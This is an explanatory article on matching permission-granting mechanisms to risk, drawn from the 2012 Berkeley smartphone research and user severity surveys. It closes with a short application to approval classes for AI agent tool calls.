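# Matching how permission is granted to the risk of the action, on smartphones and for AI agents

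## Why did researchers want more than one way to ask for permission?

An app permission is a platform's authorisation for an app to use a protected function or kind of data, such as the camera or the contacts list. Smartphones, web browsers and some desktop systems have permissions, and each needs a granting mechanism, which determines whether an app gets a permission and how much the user takes part in the decision. In 2012, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley proposed that platforms should match the mechanism to the permission. Platforms would allow functions without asking if they could do little harm, and interrupt the user only for the few that need it. The proposal was for phones, but designers of AI agents, which send messages and change files on a person's behalf, now face a similar choice.

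Older operating systems didn't have to choose how to ask for permission, because a program inherited every privilege of the person who ran it. On newer platforms, an app starts with few privileges and its developer must request the rest. Adrienne Porter Felt, the first author of the Berkeley papers, gives two purposes for permissions in the abstract of her dissertation, *Towards Comprehensible and Effective Permission Systems*. They limit the damage when an app has a security flaw, and they let users control whether outsiders reach their data. Only the second purpose requires a question on the screen, because it depends on the user's consent. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) say in *How To Ask For Permission* that platforms involve users to inform them about risks and to engage them in decisions about security and privacy.

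In 2012 the two main phone platforms asked for permission in very different ways. By Felt and colleagues' count, Android presented 124 permissions in lists that users saw before installing an app, while Apple's iOS asked about two, location and notifications, when an app requested them. But each platform used one mechanism for nearly everything it asked about. On Android, the ability to keep the phone's screen awake appeared in the same kind of list as the ability to send text messages at the owner's expense. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Felt and colleagues say that whether run-time or install-time prompts are better is the "wrong question."

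### Four granting mechanisms

The proposal rests on a comparison of four mechanisms, which the authors rank by how much of the user's attention each one takes.

With an automatic grant, the platform gives the permission without asking, ideally with a record of what the app did or a way to undo it. For example, if an app can change the phone's wallpaper without asking, a settings screen the authors sketched lets the user see which app last changed it and put the old one back. They reserve automatic grants for actions that are revertible, meaning the user can undo them with minimal effort, or low in severity, meaning abuse does little harm. A phone that vibrates for no reason is annoying, but its owner can find the app responsible and remove it. The authors accept that automatic grants may be the wrong choice if many apps abuse such a permission at once, because the annoyance could become serious.

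Trusted UI (user interface) is a button, chooser or review screen that the platform draws inside an app. Using it in the normal course of a task also grants the permission. When an app needs photos, for example, the phone can open its own photo chooser, and the user grants access by selecting two albums. Apps cannot fake the selection because only the platform controls the chooser. The user also doesn't have to consider a separate security question, since picking photos is already part of the task. But trusted UI depends on the user taking an action. A security app that detects malware by itself is reacting to an event on the phone, so the user has no natural button to press.

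A confirmation dialog, which the 2012 paper also calls a runtime consent dialog, interrupts the user to allow or deny an action as it happens. A familiar example is the iOS prompt for access to the phone's location. Designers can use a dialog for almost any permission by changing its text. Dialogs fail when nobody is there to answer. For example, an app that erases the text messages on a stolen phone cannot wait for approval from the owner, who no longer has it.

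An install-time warning is a list of permissions that the user must accept before the platform installs an app. Android used these warnings, and users had to accept the whole list or go without the app. Install-time warnings are easy to build and cover every kind of permission, including those an app will need later when the user is absent. But they interrupt people who are trying to install an app, and the lists look much alike.

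The mechanisms that require the least from users suit only some permissions, and those that suit nearly all permissions rely on users reading what they are shown. Other researchers had already argued for using trusted UI throughout a platform. Felt and colleagues say these designs were rarely adopted because they don't scale to an entire permission system. They proposed choosing a mechanism for each permission by answering a short series of questions about what it allows. Their proposal was mainly for designers of new platforms that don't review apps before publishing them.

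### Why people stop reading prompts

Much of the case for this proposal depends on the dual path model, a theory of how people answer closed questions, which have a fixed set of replies. The model distinguishes two strategies. A person who is optimizing reads the question, searches their memory for relevant information and reaches a decision that fits their beliefs. A person who is satisficing does not fully take in the question, notices whatever cues stand out and applies a simple rule such as "OK makes it go away".

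The model comes from research on opinion surveys. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment within a large American interview survey. Respondents looked at a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and named the three most desirable. About two thirds saw the list in one order and the rest saw it reversed. Good manners was chosen by 26.4% of people when it was first on the list and 10.1% when it was last. Honesty fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when it moved from near the top to near the bottom. Krosnick and Alwin explain that people often choose the first acceptable answers they see, because weighing all 13 takes effort and respondents lose nothing by giving an adequate answer.

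The Berkeley group applied the idea to permission prompts, although that experiment had nothing to do with security. This was a reasonable step, because a prompt is a closed question, usually with two answers, one of which lets the person continue what they were doing. Survey researchers expect more satisficing when a question is hard and when the respondent has little motivation to answer it well. A line about "phone state and identity" during an installation is likely to meet both conditions.

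Repetition makes matters worse because people who repeatedly see a warning, or ones like it, pay less attention to it and eventually click through without reading. This is called habituation. Felt and colleagues cite earlier research that observed it with Windows prompts, browser security warnings and Android's install-time lists. They add that the effect carries over to other warnings that look similar. If so, a pointless prompt also makes people less likely to read an important one that comes after it.

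As evidence, the researchers cite *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), a field experiment that tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that people accept when they install software, the more blindly users accepted it. Users were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the button labels pointed to a voluntary choice. The experiment varied the look of the dialog but not how many licence agreements each person had seen before, and Böhme and Köpsell describe habituation to such agreements as the presumed cause. In an abstract quoted on Shostack + Friends Blog, a later research team made the broader complaint that studies had measured habituation at a single point in time, although it develops over time.

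### What Android and Windows users did

The group's best evidence came from its own work on Android. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues ran two studies with different weaknesses so that they could check the results against each other. In September 2011 they recruited 308 Android users through advertisements inside apps and had them complete a questionnaire on their phones. A month later they met 25 other users, all from the San Francisco Bay Area, in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and revealed only at the end that they worked on security.

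Of the 308 people in the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate their concern for security, so the observed installations are better evidence. In those, 4 of 24 participants (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 (42%) did not look but knew the list existed, and 10 (42%) did not know it existed. The researchers left out one person who had never completed an installation without help. Because the group was small, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from 5% to 37%, but the close match with the larger survey makes the figure easier to believe.

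Some participants' remarks suggest habituation. Three of the ten who knew about the list said, without being asked, that they used to look at it but had stopped. One woman said her worry about location had faded because so many of the apps she installed requested it. Android displayed permission warnings for about 90% of apps, so a careful user had to read many warnings, most of them for apps that gave no cause for concern. Two of those who had never read the list thought it was legal terms of use, as the licence-agreement experiment would suggest.

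Paying attention to permission warnings would not have been enough, because many people misunderstood them. The survey included a quiz in which each person saw three warnings and chose what each one allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right (2.6%), and 21% of all answers were correct. An answer counted as correct only if the person chose every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Still, the errors mattered. The permission to call phone numbers directly appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 30 chose the right answer. In the coffee shop, the researchers asked people whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly,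 which is no better than guessing.

Felt, Ha and colleagues called the system of permission warnings neither a total success nor a complete failure. Five of the 25 coffee-shop participants were aware of permissions and could correctly explain at least 70% of those they described. A partly overlapping group of five gave concrete details of apps they had refused to install because of permissions. The researchers thought that a well-informed minority might protect everyone else by writing critical reviews.

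User Account Control in Windows asks for consent when a program requests administrator rights. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) showed fake versions of these prompts to people who were busy with other tasks, and most clicked through them, according to Felt, Egelman and colleagues. The slides for the Berkeley talk give the share who consented as 95%, but this is only a rough indication because they don't break the figure down by type of prompt. People may also click more readily when completing a researcher's tasks than they would at home. Even with a generous allowance for that, a dialog offers little protection if most people accept it when it is fake.

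Together, the two bodies of evidence make it hard to defend either platform's reliance on a single mechanism. Android's designers had put the warnings at installation because they feared that too many prompts would teach people to press OK to anything, but most people ignored the installation screen too. Moving all 124 permissions into dialogs would have brought back the problem the designers were trying to avoid. The failures of install-time lists and dialogs are a reason to try something else, but neither study compared a platform that mixes mechanisms with one that does not, and the Berkeley group said that a full usability evaluation of its own model was still to come.

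### Two principles for spending attention

The authors drew two principles from this material. The first is to conserve the user's attention and use it only for permissions with severe consequences. They treat attention as a shared, finite resource, citing Böhme and Grossklags (2011), *The security cost of cheap user interaction*. They compare its overuse to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture ruin it because each gains from grazing one more animal. A developer loses almost nothing by adding a prompt, but it leaves the user with less attention for every other warning they see that year.

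The other principle is to avoid, where possible, interrupting the user's main task with an explicit security decision. People pick up a phone to check their email or install a game, and if a security question gets in the way, they give whatever answer dismisses it fastest. This is why the researchers think highly of trusted UI. A user has a reason to pay attention to a photo chooser, for example, because a careless selection sends the wrong photos.

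The goals of conserving users' attention and avoiding interruptions can conflict. A severe action that the user did not start may require interrupting them, and Felt and colleagues concede that dialogs and install-time warnings cannot be avoided altogether. Conserving attention also requires telling severe permissions from trivial ones. The researchers proposed surveying users to find out which permissions are severe, rather than leaving that to designers' judgement.

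### The same choice for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. A tool call is one request to a tool, with its arguments, such as sending a given message to a given address. An approval class is a group of agent actions under the same rule, which either lets the agent run them without asking, requires it to ask the user first, or blocks them.

Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a work trip. The agent might read a calendar, search a dozen airline pages, draft an email to a colleague, send it and pay for a ticket. If the agent's designers require approval for every tool call, the user faces a run of similar dialogs about a task they wanted to hand off, and people satisfice in that situation. If the designers ask for blanket approval at the start, the user accepts a list of powers before knowing how the agent will use them, as Android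 users did in 2012. Searching airline pages changes nothing and the user can delete a draft, but sending an email or buying a non-refundable ticket is hard to undo. A designer who wants to treat these actions differently has to decide which approval class each belongs in, and on what grounds.

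## How were smartphone permissions ranked by the harm users perceive?

For *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012) surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about 99 risks associated with 54 privileges, the protected functions and data that permissions control. To their knowledge, none of the major smartphone platforms had based its choice of warnings on research with users. Earlier research on mobile privacy had looked only at the risks of sharing location. Felt and colleagues used the survey results to pick out low-severity permissions for their procedure.

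The list has more risks than privileges because an app can abuse one privilege in several ways. For example, an app that can edit the contacts list might delete every entry or fill it with junk. People therefore rated specific harms, so a designer who wants a single severity score for a permission has to decide whether to use the rating for its worst abuse or its most likely one.

### The questions and the ranking

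Respondents rated how upset they would be if an app did something without their permission, from 1 ("indifferent") to 5 ("very upset"). Lee, Egelman and colleagues reused this format and five of the scenarios in *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (2015). They asked, for example, how the person would feel if an app "vibrated your phone without asking you first".

Describing the harm itself avoids the misunderstandings that Android's install-time warnings caused, because people don't need technical knowledge to imagine a phone vibrating for no reason.

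The survey's respondents were most upset by losing their phone or having it permanently disabled, followed by apps that run up charges, according to the review by Kraus, Fiebig and colleagues in *Analyzing End-Users' Knowledge and Feelings Surrounding Smartphone Security and Privacy*. They thought losing their contacts was worse than losing other data on the phone, and they worried about apps sharing private information with advertisers. They were less troubled by a drained battery or attacks on the phone's network connection. Location was not a high-ranked concern either, despite all the research on it.

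Later accounts of the smartphone research differ on how seriously people took covert recording. Kraus and colleagues say people did not see it as a major threat, while Lee and colleagues say earlier smartphone studies found video capture to be among the most sensitive kinds of access. This may be because people react differently to an app that makes a recording and one that shows it to someone.

The Berkeley researchers also asked 41 smartphone users to discuss the risks in their own words. The users found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones. These comments help interpret the ranking because ratings on a five-point scale don't show what a person would do about the harm.

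To estimate how often the risks occur relative to one another, Felt, Egelman and Wagner asked the 3,115 respondents about their experiences with misbehaving apps. People can report only what they notice and recognise as an app's fault. For *Attitudes to IT Security when Using a Smartphone*, Benenson, Kroll-Peters and Krupp (2012) interviewed 24 people. Seven reported problems with their device, all of them things like crashes and short battery life. One participant had clicked a link by mistake and ended up in a paid subscription, but mentioned it only when the interviewers asked specifically about security. Asking directly about misbehaving apps may prompt people to recall such cases, but it cannot reveal an app that copied someone's messages without leaving a sign.

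### Counting only the highest rating

The researchers ranked the risks by their "very upset" rate, the share of respondents who gave a scenario the highest of the five ratings. If 120 of the 150 people who rate a scenario choose 5, its rate is 80%.

Ranking scenarios by the very upset rate avoids having to guess the distances between points on the rating scale. Averaging the ratings would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and people may not use the scale that way. Suppose that half the respondents give one scenario a 5 and the other half give it a 2, while everyone gives another scenario a 4. The averages are 3.5 and 4, so the scenario that everyone rated 4 looks worse. If a 5, or "very upset", is really much more than one point above a 4 and should count as 8, the averages become 5 and 4 and the order reverses.

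The other reason for using it is that most people are at least a little upset when a device acts without permission. Lee and colleagues collected 13,894 ratings in their survey, distributed as follows:

| Rating | Number of ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (indifferent) | 759 | 5% |
| 2 | 918 | 7% |
| 3 | 1,452 | 10% |
| 4 | 2,421 | 17% |
| 5 (very upset) | 8,344 | 60% |

Because 95% of the ratings were 2 or higher, asking whether people are upset at all would hardly separate the scenarios. The highest rating divides the answers more evenly, so it can show larger differences between scenarios.

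The simplification loses some information. A scenario that everyone rates 4 has a very upset rate of 0%, the same as one that leaves everyone indifferent. Nothing that extreme occurred in the wearables survey, where even the least upsetting kind of data, the person's gender, had a rate of 15%. In practice, the worst scenarios are hard to rank because their rates bunch near 100%. Video of the respondent unclothed had a rate of 95.97% and bank account information 95.91%. With roughly 150 ratings for each, that difference is far too small to show which is worse.

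### A test of the method on wearable devices

Lee and colleagues ran their survey in August 2014 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 2,250 people in the United States and kept 1,782. Most of those excluded had failed at least one of two comprehension questions. The researchers invented a head-worn computer called the Cubetastic3000 so that opinions about real products such as Google Glass wouldn't affect the answers. Respondents rated how they would feel if an app on the device learned something about them and shared it without asking first. The researchers combined 72 types of data with four recipients to make 288 scenarios, and gave each person six at random.

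This design tests something that a plain list of risks cannot, which is whether the severity of a disclosure depends on who receives the data. On average, 42% of respondents were very upset when the data went only to the app's own server. The rate was about 70% for friends, 72% for the public and 75% for work contacts. The averages hide large differences between kinds of data, as these examples show:

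| Data shared without asking | App's server only | Friends | Work contacts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account information | 90% | 94% | 100% | 95% |
| Medical conditions | 40% | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Web history | 37% | 74% | 86% | 70% |
| Location to within metres | 25% | 57% | 63% | 92% |
| Heart rate | 9% | 21% | 44% | 36% |

Some of these cells have as few as 35 ratings, so chance could move a rate by 17 percentage points in either direction. The gap for location between 25% and 92% is still much too wide to be due to chance. Users rated sharing bank details as severe whoever receives them, so a designer could rely on a single score for that data. A single score for location would be misleading, because it would combine an app that keeps the data on its server with one that publishes the user's movements.

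The researchers describe the effect of the recipient as small, but this appears to be a mistake in calculation. They report its size as φ (phi), a measure of association that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. For the difference between work contacts and an app's server they give φ = 0.11. Their chi-square statistic, χ², is 565.91 and the number of ratings, n, is 5,083. The correct formula is

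$$\varphi = \sqrt{\chi^2/n} = \sqrt{565.91/5083} \approx 0.33$$

and the reported 0.11 is the value before taking the square root. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. The differences among friends, work contacts and the public remain slight after the correction, at about 0.06 or less. The test also assumes that every rating is independent, although each person gave several. The researchers repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen rating per person and reached the same conclusion.

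Data type still mattered most. The researchers compared statistical models that predicted whether someone would be very upset, using a score that is lower when a model fits better. A model that used only the recipient scored 12,459, and one that used only the data type scored 11,383. The best model, at 9,610, combined both with the respondent's gender and general attitude to privacy. Data type mattered so much partly because the data in the scenarios ranged from the language someone speaks to video of them unclothed. The recipient might matter more in a survey with a narrower range of data and more varied recipients, such as advertisers or the police.

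### Repeating five smartphone scenarios

The same survey included five scenarios from among those that the 2012 respondents had found least and most concerning. Every participant rated two of them for a smartphone, which gives an average of about 700 ratings per scenario. Another 159 ratings or so came from people who received one of the five as a question about the Cubetastic3000, or only about 30 per scenario. The very upset rates were:

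| What the app does without asking | Smartphone | Cubetastic3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrates the device | 6% | 15% |
| Connects to a Bluetooth device | 20% | 44% |
| Takes screenshots of other apps | 56% | 53% |
| Unmutes a phone call | 58% | 87% |
| Makes calls or sends texts that cost money | 92% | 86% |

The order is nearly the same for both devices. Only the last two actions change places, and their rates on the Cubetastic3000 are too close to tell apart. The rates themselves are less stable, and the rate for a Bluetooth connection more than doubles. This is some evidence that a ranking can carry over to a new device even if the percentages do not, but the test was easy because the five scenarios were chosen to be far apart.

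Overall, 47% of participants were very upset about the smartphone scenarios and 59% about the same scenarios on the wearable. The 2015 paper describes this difference as statistically significant but negligible, with an effect size of 0.08. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016) left the comparison out of the main results in a later version of the study, *Information Disclosure Concerns in The Age of Wearable Computing*, called it "misguided" and reported no significant difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people worry more about unfamiliar devices.

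### What the ranking can support

A very upset rate measures how people expect to react if a harm happens, not how likely the harm is. A designer who wants to reduce total harm needs to know both, because a moderate harm that affects every user each week can matter more than a terrible one that almost never occurs. The 2012 researchers therefore offered their data on misbehaving apps alongside the ranking. But the two can't simply be multiplied together, because a rate of 92% for premium-rate calls and 6% for vibration doesn't make the calls fifteen times as bad. Past misbehaviour also doesn't reliably predict future misbehaviour, since developers may abuse a permission more often once the platform stops warning people about it.

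Lee and colleagues accept that the rate allows comparisons between scenarios but does not establish how upset people would be if a single one occurred. The rate also leaves out the benefit of letting an app act. Someone who would be very upset if an app secretly shared their location may gladly share it with a navigation app. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) showed 36 people what apps had accessed on their phones during a week and asked what they would have blocked. Their answers depended on how private they considered the data and on whether they understood why the app needed it. A ranking made without context captures only how private people consider the data.

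A rating scale can partly account for how useful a risky action is. *Tyche* (2018), a study of smart home permissions, separates two kinds of high-risk action that the 2012 scale does not distinguish. Respondents choose "very concerned" for an action that is dangerous but useful when used as intended, and "would not allow" for one that is better left disabled.

A harder problem is that respondents may not know what a harm would lead to. Most people can picture a phone bill full of premium-rate calls more easily than what a stranger could infer from months of heart-rate readings. Only 27.5% of respondents in the wearables survey were very upset at the thought of an app sharing their heart rate. Biometric data as a whole had the lowest rate of the six categories of data, at 46%. Lee and colleagues were surprised by this and suspected that people misunderstood what could happen if someone stole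 such data. Of their respondents, 83% did not own a wearable device.

*Privacy across the boundary* (2026), a study of voice assistants in the home, asked participants to consider all potential disclosures and harms, because not every user knew of every possible harm. That instruction may not help, since it can't give people knowledge they lack. *Tyche* is designed to address the problem more directly by collecting ratings from users who saw only a description of what each operation does, users with more information, and experts. If ratings rise once people learn the consequences, the original low ratings reflected ignorance and are a poor reason to leave out a warning.

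Finally, a ranking averages over differences between people. In the wearables survey, people who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns also tended to have higher "very upset" rates (a correlation of 0.45). A permission with a rate of 20% may be harmless to most users but serious for one in five. For example, someone hiding from a violent former partner has more reason to fear location sharing than the average respondent.

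What people say may also differ from what they do. *Catering to Your Concerns* (2018) examined the permission settings of 36 volunteers approached in places such as universities and shopping centres. The researchers measured concern as the share of a person's apps for which that person had changed a setting. This share ranged from about 62% to nearly 100% for location, which had placed only modestly in the 2012 ranking, and was below 25% for every other permission. The contrast shows that severity ratings are a poor substitute for evidence about which permissions people want to control. The 2012 ranking could still be right, since people may adjust location often because so many apps request it, and still think a deleted contacts list would be worse.

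### The case for asking users anyway

The best defence of the method is that users can report much of the harm, including annoyance, embarrassment and loss of trust, better than designers can guess it. An engineer can work out what an app could do with access to a photo library, but not how much it would hurt someone if their colleagues saw the pictures. The alternative in 2012 was for each platform to follow its own judgement, and the platforms had reached different answers.

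Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a design based on their results would be a vast improvement on fixing problems afterwards or ignoring users' concerns, though they expect no such design to satisfy users in every situation. They add that platforms can use users' preferences even in permission systems that never ask the user anything.

The method can also be useful without being precise. A designer deciding whether vibration and premium-rate texts deserve the same warning can rely on their rates of 6% and 92%, because neither sampling error nor a change of wording is likely to reverse that order. The ranking helps much less with screenshots and unmuted calls, at 56% and 58%, so the designer should use other considerations there.

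Users who overrate a harm see a prompt they didn't need and give the next one a little less attention, but if they underrate a harm because they don't understand it, the platform may grant the permission automatically and they may never find out what it allowed. Before a platform removes a warning because of a low rating, it therefore makes sense for experts to check for consequences that respondents missed. High ratings need less checking, because a harm that most people find very upsetting is worth taking seriously even if experts think it unlikely.

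Somebody must also decide where low severity ends, because the ranking has no natural boundary. The 41 people who discussed the risks associated the low end with annoyance and the high end with retribution. An unrequested Bluetooth connection on a smartphone would count as serious with a cut-off of 15%, but as an annoyance with a cut-off of 25%.

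## How does the 2012 procedure choose a mechanism for each permission?

In the procedure from *How To Ask For Permission*, a designer answers up to five questions about each permission, stopping as soon as an answer settles the mechanism. The designer uses the severity ranking for only one question, a yes-or-no judgement of whether abuse of the permission would be just an annoyance. The other four concern practical matters, such as whether the user can undo the action and whether anyone is there to approve it.

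Felt and colleagues present the questions as a flow chart, which amounts to this algorithm:

1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abuses the permission, is the result just an annoyance? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the request? If so, use trusted UI.
4. Can the user alter the action? If so, use trusted UI.
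5. Does the action need to work without the user's immediate approval? If so, use an install-time warning. If not, use a confirmation dialog.

The designer therefore tries the mechanisms roughly in the order in which the authors prefer them, with install-time warnings as the last resort.

In the slides for their talk, Felt and colleagues shorten the procedure by leaving out the question about altering the action. Their example is recording with the microphone. Nobody can undo a recording, and abuse would be worse than an annoyance, but users normally start one themselves, so the microphone gets trusted UI.

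### Granting without asking

The authors justify automatic grants by comparing phones to the web. Any website can play sound or open pop-up alerts without permission, and the web is still usable because people leave sites that annoy them. A phone owner can likewise uninstall an annoying app, but only after working out which app is responsible.

Felt and colleagues therefore want automatic grants to come with an audit mechanism. The platform might show a notification that names the app responsible, or keep a record in the settings of which app last set the clock. Records can also deter abuse where developers sell through a central market, because developers don't want users to trace a nuisance to their app and leave a bad review. An undo option would reverse the change itself, whereas with only a record, the owner can see which app changed the clock but still has to correct it.

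Whether an action is revertible depends partly on the platform. Changing the wallpaper, for example, is easy to reverse if the phone keeps the old picture. A designer can sometimes remove the need for a prompt by building an undo feature, which is more useful than rewriting a risky permission's warning. The owner still has to notice the change. A new wallpaper is obvious, but someone may not discover an altered phone number in their contacts until they need to call it.

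### Granting through the user's own action

Trusted UI covers permissions that are too risky to grant automatically but that people use as part of a task. Sending a text message on iOS already worked this way in 2012. An app could write the message and choose the recipient, but the phone showed an editable preview and sent nothing until the user pressed the send button. The authors also propose buttons inside an app's own screen. The developer leaves a space where the platform draws the button, perhaps with the recipient's number on it.

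The question about altering the action covers cases in which the app starts the action. Suppose an app tries to add a list of football matches to the calendar. The user didn't ask for each entry, but the platform can show the entries on a review screen where the user can edit or remove them before accepting.

Felt and colleagues drew on *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012), which describes an experimental operating system with built-in permission-granting buttons. A press counts as consent only if the user saw the button, so the system activates a button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. This prevents an app from moving the button under a finger that is about to tap something else. The system also ignores clicks that an app generates itself.

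A dishonest developer can still mislead people about what a button is for. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a noughts-and-crosses game in which the circles are really buttons that grant access to the user's location. They reply that developers can play similar tricks with prompts, and that a developer who does this shows a clear intent to deceive and risks legal action. The comparison with prompts is fair, but pressing a trusted button is good evidence of what the user wanted only when the surrounding app is honest about the task.

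Trusted UI also takes more design work than a dialog because the same button has to suit many different apps. Felt and colleagues suggest letting developers choose its size, position and colours. Roesner and colleagues examined existing controls in popular Android apps and judged that limited choices of this kind would be enough for 40 of 55. The other 15 would need extensive customisation or a change to the app's design.

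### When the platform has to interrupt

If the user neither starts the action nor can alter it, the designer must choose between a dialog and an install-time warning. A dialog at least appears when the app is about to act, so the user may be able to tell why. It can also be tailored to the action. For example, the 2012 paper shows a dialog written specifically for pairing a phone with a Bluetooth device, alongside the standard iOS prompt.

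An install-time warning appears before the user has seen the app do anything. Felt and colleagues add that people may wrongly believe an app must ask again before using a permission they accepted at installation. Someone who believes this has little reason to read the warning carefully.

### Seven permissions worked through

The paper gives or implies a mechanism for each permission below, but it doesn't state the answer to every question, so the answers here are a reconstruction from its examples. A dash means an earlier answer already determined the mechanism.

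| Permission | Easy to undo? | Just an annoyance? | User starts it? | User can alter it? | Must work without approval? | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the wallpaper | Yes | – | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Vibrate the phone | No | Yes | – | – | – | Automatic grant |
| Read photos | No | No | Usually | – | – | Trusted UI (chooser) |
| Add calendar events | No | No | Not always | Yes | – | Trusted UI (review screen) |
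| Send a text message | No | No | Usually | – | – | Trusted UI (send button) |
| Read the location | No | No | Not reliably | No | No | Confirmation dialog |
| Wipe a stolen phone | No | No | No | No | Yes | Install-time warning |

Several of these answers are open to dispute. For instance, a user can delete one unwanted calendar event in seconds, but not fifty scattered over a year. The procedure sets no threshold for "minimal effort".

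Text messages are harder to place than the table suggests. Wijesekera and colleagues, who include two of the 2012 authors, list the 12 Android permissions that they say the procedure assigns to dialogs, including sending texts. Yet the 2012 paper uses a send button as an example of trusted UI. Trusted UI makes sense when someone writes a message and presses send, because that person has started the action, while a dialog makes sense for an app that automatically replies to a missed call.

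Location has the same problem. Felt and colleagues would use trusted UI if people "typically" start the action. We can check this against the work of Roesner and colleagues, who explored 100 popular Android apps and classified 143 cases in which an app used a protected resource. In 89 cases (62%), the app needed access only in direct response to something the user did. That was true of all 14 uses of the microphone but only 22 of the 43 uses of location. In another 11 location cases, the app used the data for something other than its main purpose, such as advertising.

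A dialog is defensible for location if only half of the uses of location follow from a user's action, but someone who taps "find restaurants near me" then gets a prompt that tells them nothing new. *User-Driven Access Control* offers a location button for such cases. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly recommends that platforms authorise background use separately from use during an interaction.

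The mechanism for wiping a phone depends on who is holding it. An owner who erases a phone before selling it can press a trusted button, and Roesner and colleagues include wiping among the functions such a button could control. After a theft, the owner can't press anything on the phone, so they must have approved the wipe earlier.

The platform could also ask for approval before a remote wipe is needed by doing so when the user switches on that feature in an anti-theft app, rather than at installation. Roesner and colleagues propose something close to this for actions that run at a set time or place, with a platform-drawn control beside the settings where the user chooses the conditions. They would also let a button grant permanent access. Felt and colleagues don't count a "permanent access" button as trusted UI because pressing it is not part of an app's normal workflow. That is reasonable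 for a camera app, but turning on remote wiping is much of the reason for installing an anti-theft app.

### Why a camera button was not enough

Felt and colleagues chose trusted UI for taking still photos, with a shutter button drawn by the platform. But they found that earlier designs for trusted camera controls would not meet the needs of many popular photo apps.

Augmented-reality apps were one difficulty, because they draw labels or figures over the live picture and so can't use a design in which the platform shows its own uncovered preview. Another was apps that take pictures without a button press. For example, a cycling app might take a picture automatically at regular distances during a ride. In the 2012 design, the cyclist would press the platform's video button at the start, and a recording notice would flash until the app stopped taking pictures.

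Live filters are also a problem, because an app that previews a photo in sepia needs the image before the user grants access by pressing the shutter button. The proposed solution is an optional preview screen on which the platform applies the effect for the app.

These solutions keep the camera out of the dialog class, but they have drawbacks. The cycling app gets access to video for the whole ride although it needs only occasional photos. A platform that applies filters for apps has to support the effects developers want, or developers will ask for direct access to the camera. The five questions take little time to answer, and most of the work is changing the platform so that the preferred answer is possible.

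### The 83 permissions and 20 apps

To apply the procedure to phones in general, the researchers combined Android's permissions, the capabilities in Windows Phone 7, the prompts in iOS and Mozilla's proposed functions for web apps. They split permissions that were too broad and merged duplicates. For example, Android's permissions to start an app automatically and to keep it running became a single permission to "run all the time". They then assigned a mechanism to each of the 83 resulting permissions. The slides for the talk give results for 76 permissions, but the counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

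| Mechanism | Share of 83 in the paper | Approximate number | Share of 76 in the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grant | 55% | 46 | 60% |
| Trusted UI | 23% | 19 | 21% |
| Confirmation dialog | 16% | 13 | 11% |
| Install-time warning | 6% | 5 | 7% |

On either list, about four in five permissions need no interruption. The exact shares matter less because they depend on how finely the researchers divided the permissions. Splitting one harmless setting into five, for example, would have raised the share of automatic grants without reducing the number of prompts. The result also assumes that platforms would build the audit records, choosers and buttons that the researchers devised.

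The list by Wijesekera and colleagues gives an idea of which permissions were left for dialogs. Besides location and sending texts, it includes reading stored texts, the call history and the browser history. It also includes seeing the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, because an app can use them to work out where the phone is.

To estimate how many dialogs users would see, the researchers tried out the 20 most popular free iPhone apps by hand and matched what each app did to the 83 permissions. Under the proposal, five of the apps would show one dialog each and the rest would show none, an average of 0.25 per app. iOS already showed all five dialogs. They must have been location prompts, since iOS asked only about location and notifications, and the proposal would grant notifications automatically.

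The average app would contain 0.60 trusted UI elements, and no app would contain more than three. Most apps would need no changes because they already used elements such as the phone's photo chooser. Three similar apps would have to replace their own camera buttons and contact choosers with the platform's, and let the platform display their photo filters.

This review involved no users, so it shows how many prompts people would see but not whether they would read them more carefully because there were fewer. Felt and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary in their abstract and conclude only that the approach could plausibly work without causing habituation. When a participant asked after the talk how researchers should evaluate such proposals, Felt suggested building prototypes and trying them in small pilot studies or focus groups (David Barrera, conference report, *7th USENIX Workshop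 on Hot Topics in Security (HotSec ’12)*, 2012).

Counting dialogs per app also leaves out how often each dialog appears. When Wijesekera and colleagues logged what apps did on Android phones, 91 of 300 apps (30%) used at least one ability that the procedure assigns to dialogs, close to the five in 20 on the iPhone. But for the average person, apps used those abilities to reach sensitive data or send texts 5,111 times a day. Nobody could answer that many dialogs, and the five questions don't determine whether the platform should ask once or every time.

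### Where harm enters, and where it doesn't

Harm affects only whether the platform involves the user. Once a designer decides that misusing a permission would be more than an annoyance, the choice of mechanism depends on what is feasible. A text message that costs a few pence and a photo that could end someone's career both get trusted UI, because the user starts both actions.

A permission that could do more harm therefore doesn't always demand more effort from the user. The most awkward case is a severe action that has to run unattended. Wiping a phone, for example, could destroy years of messages and photos, but the procedure assigns it an install-time warning, the mechanism the authors trust least and one that most Android users ignored.

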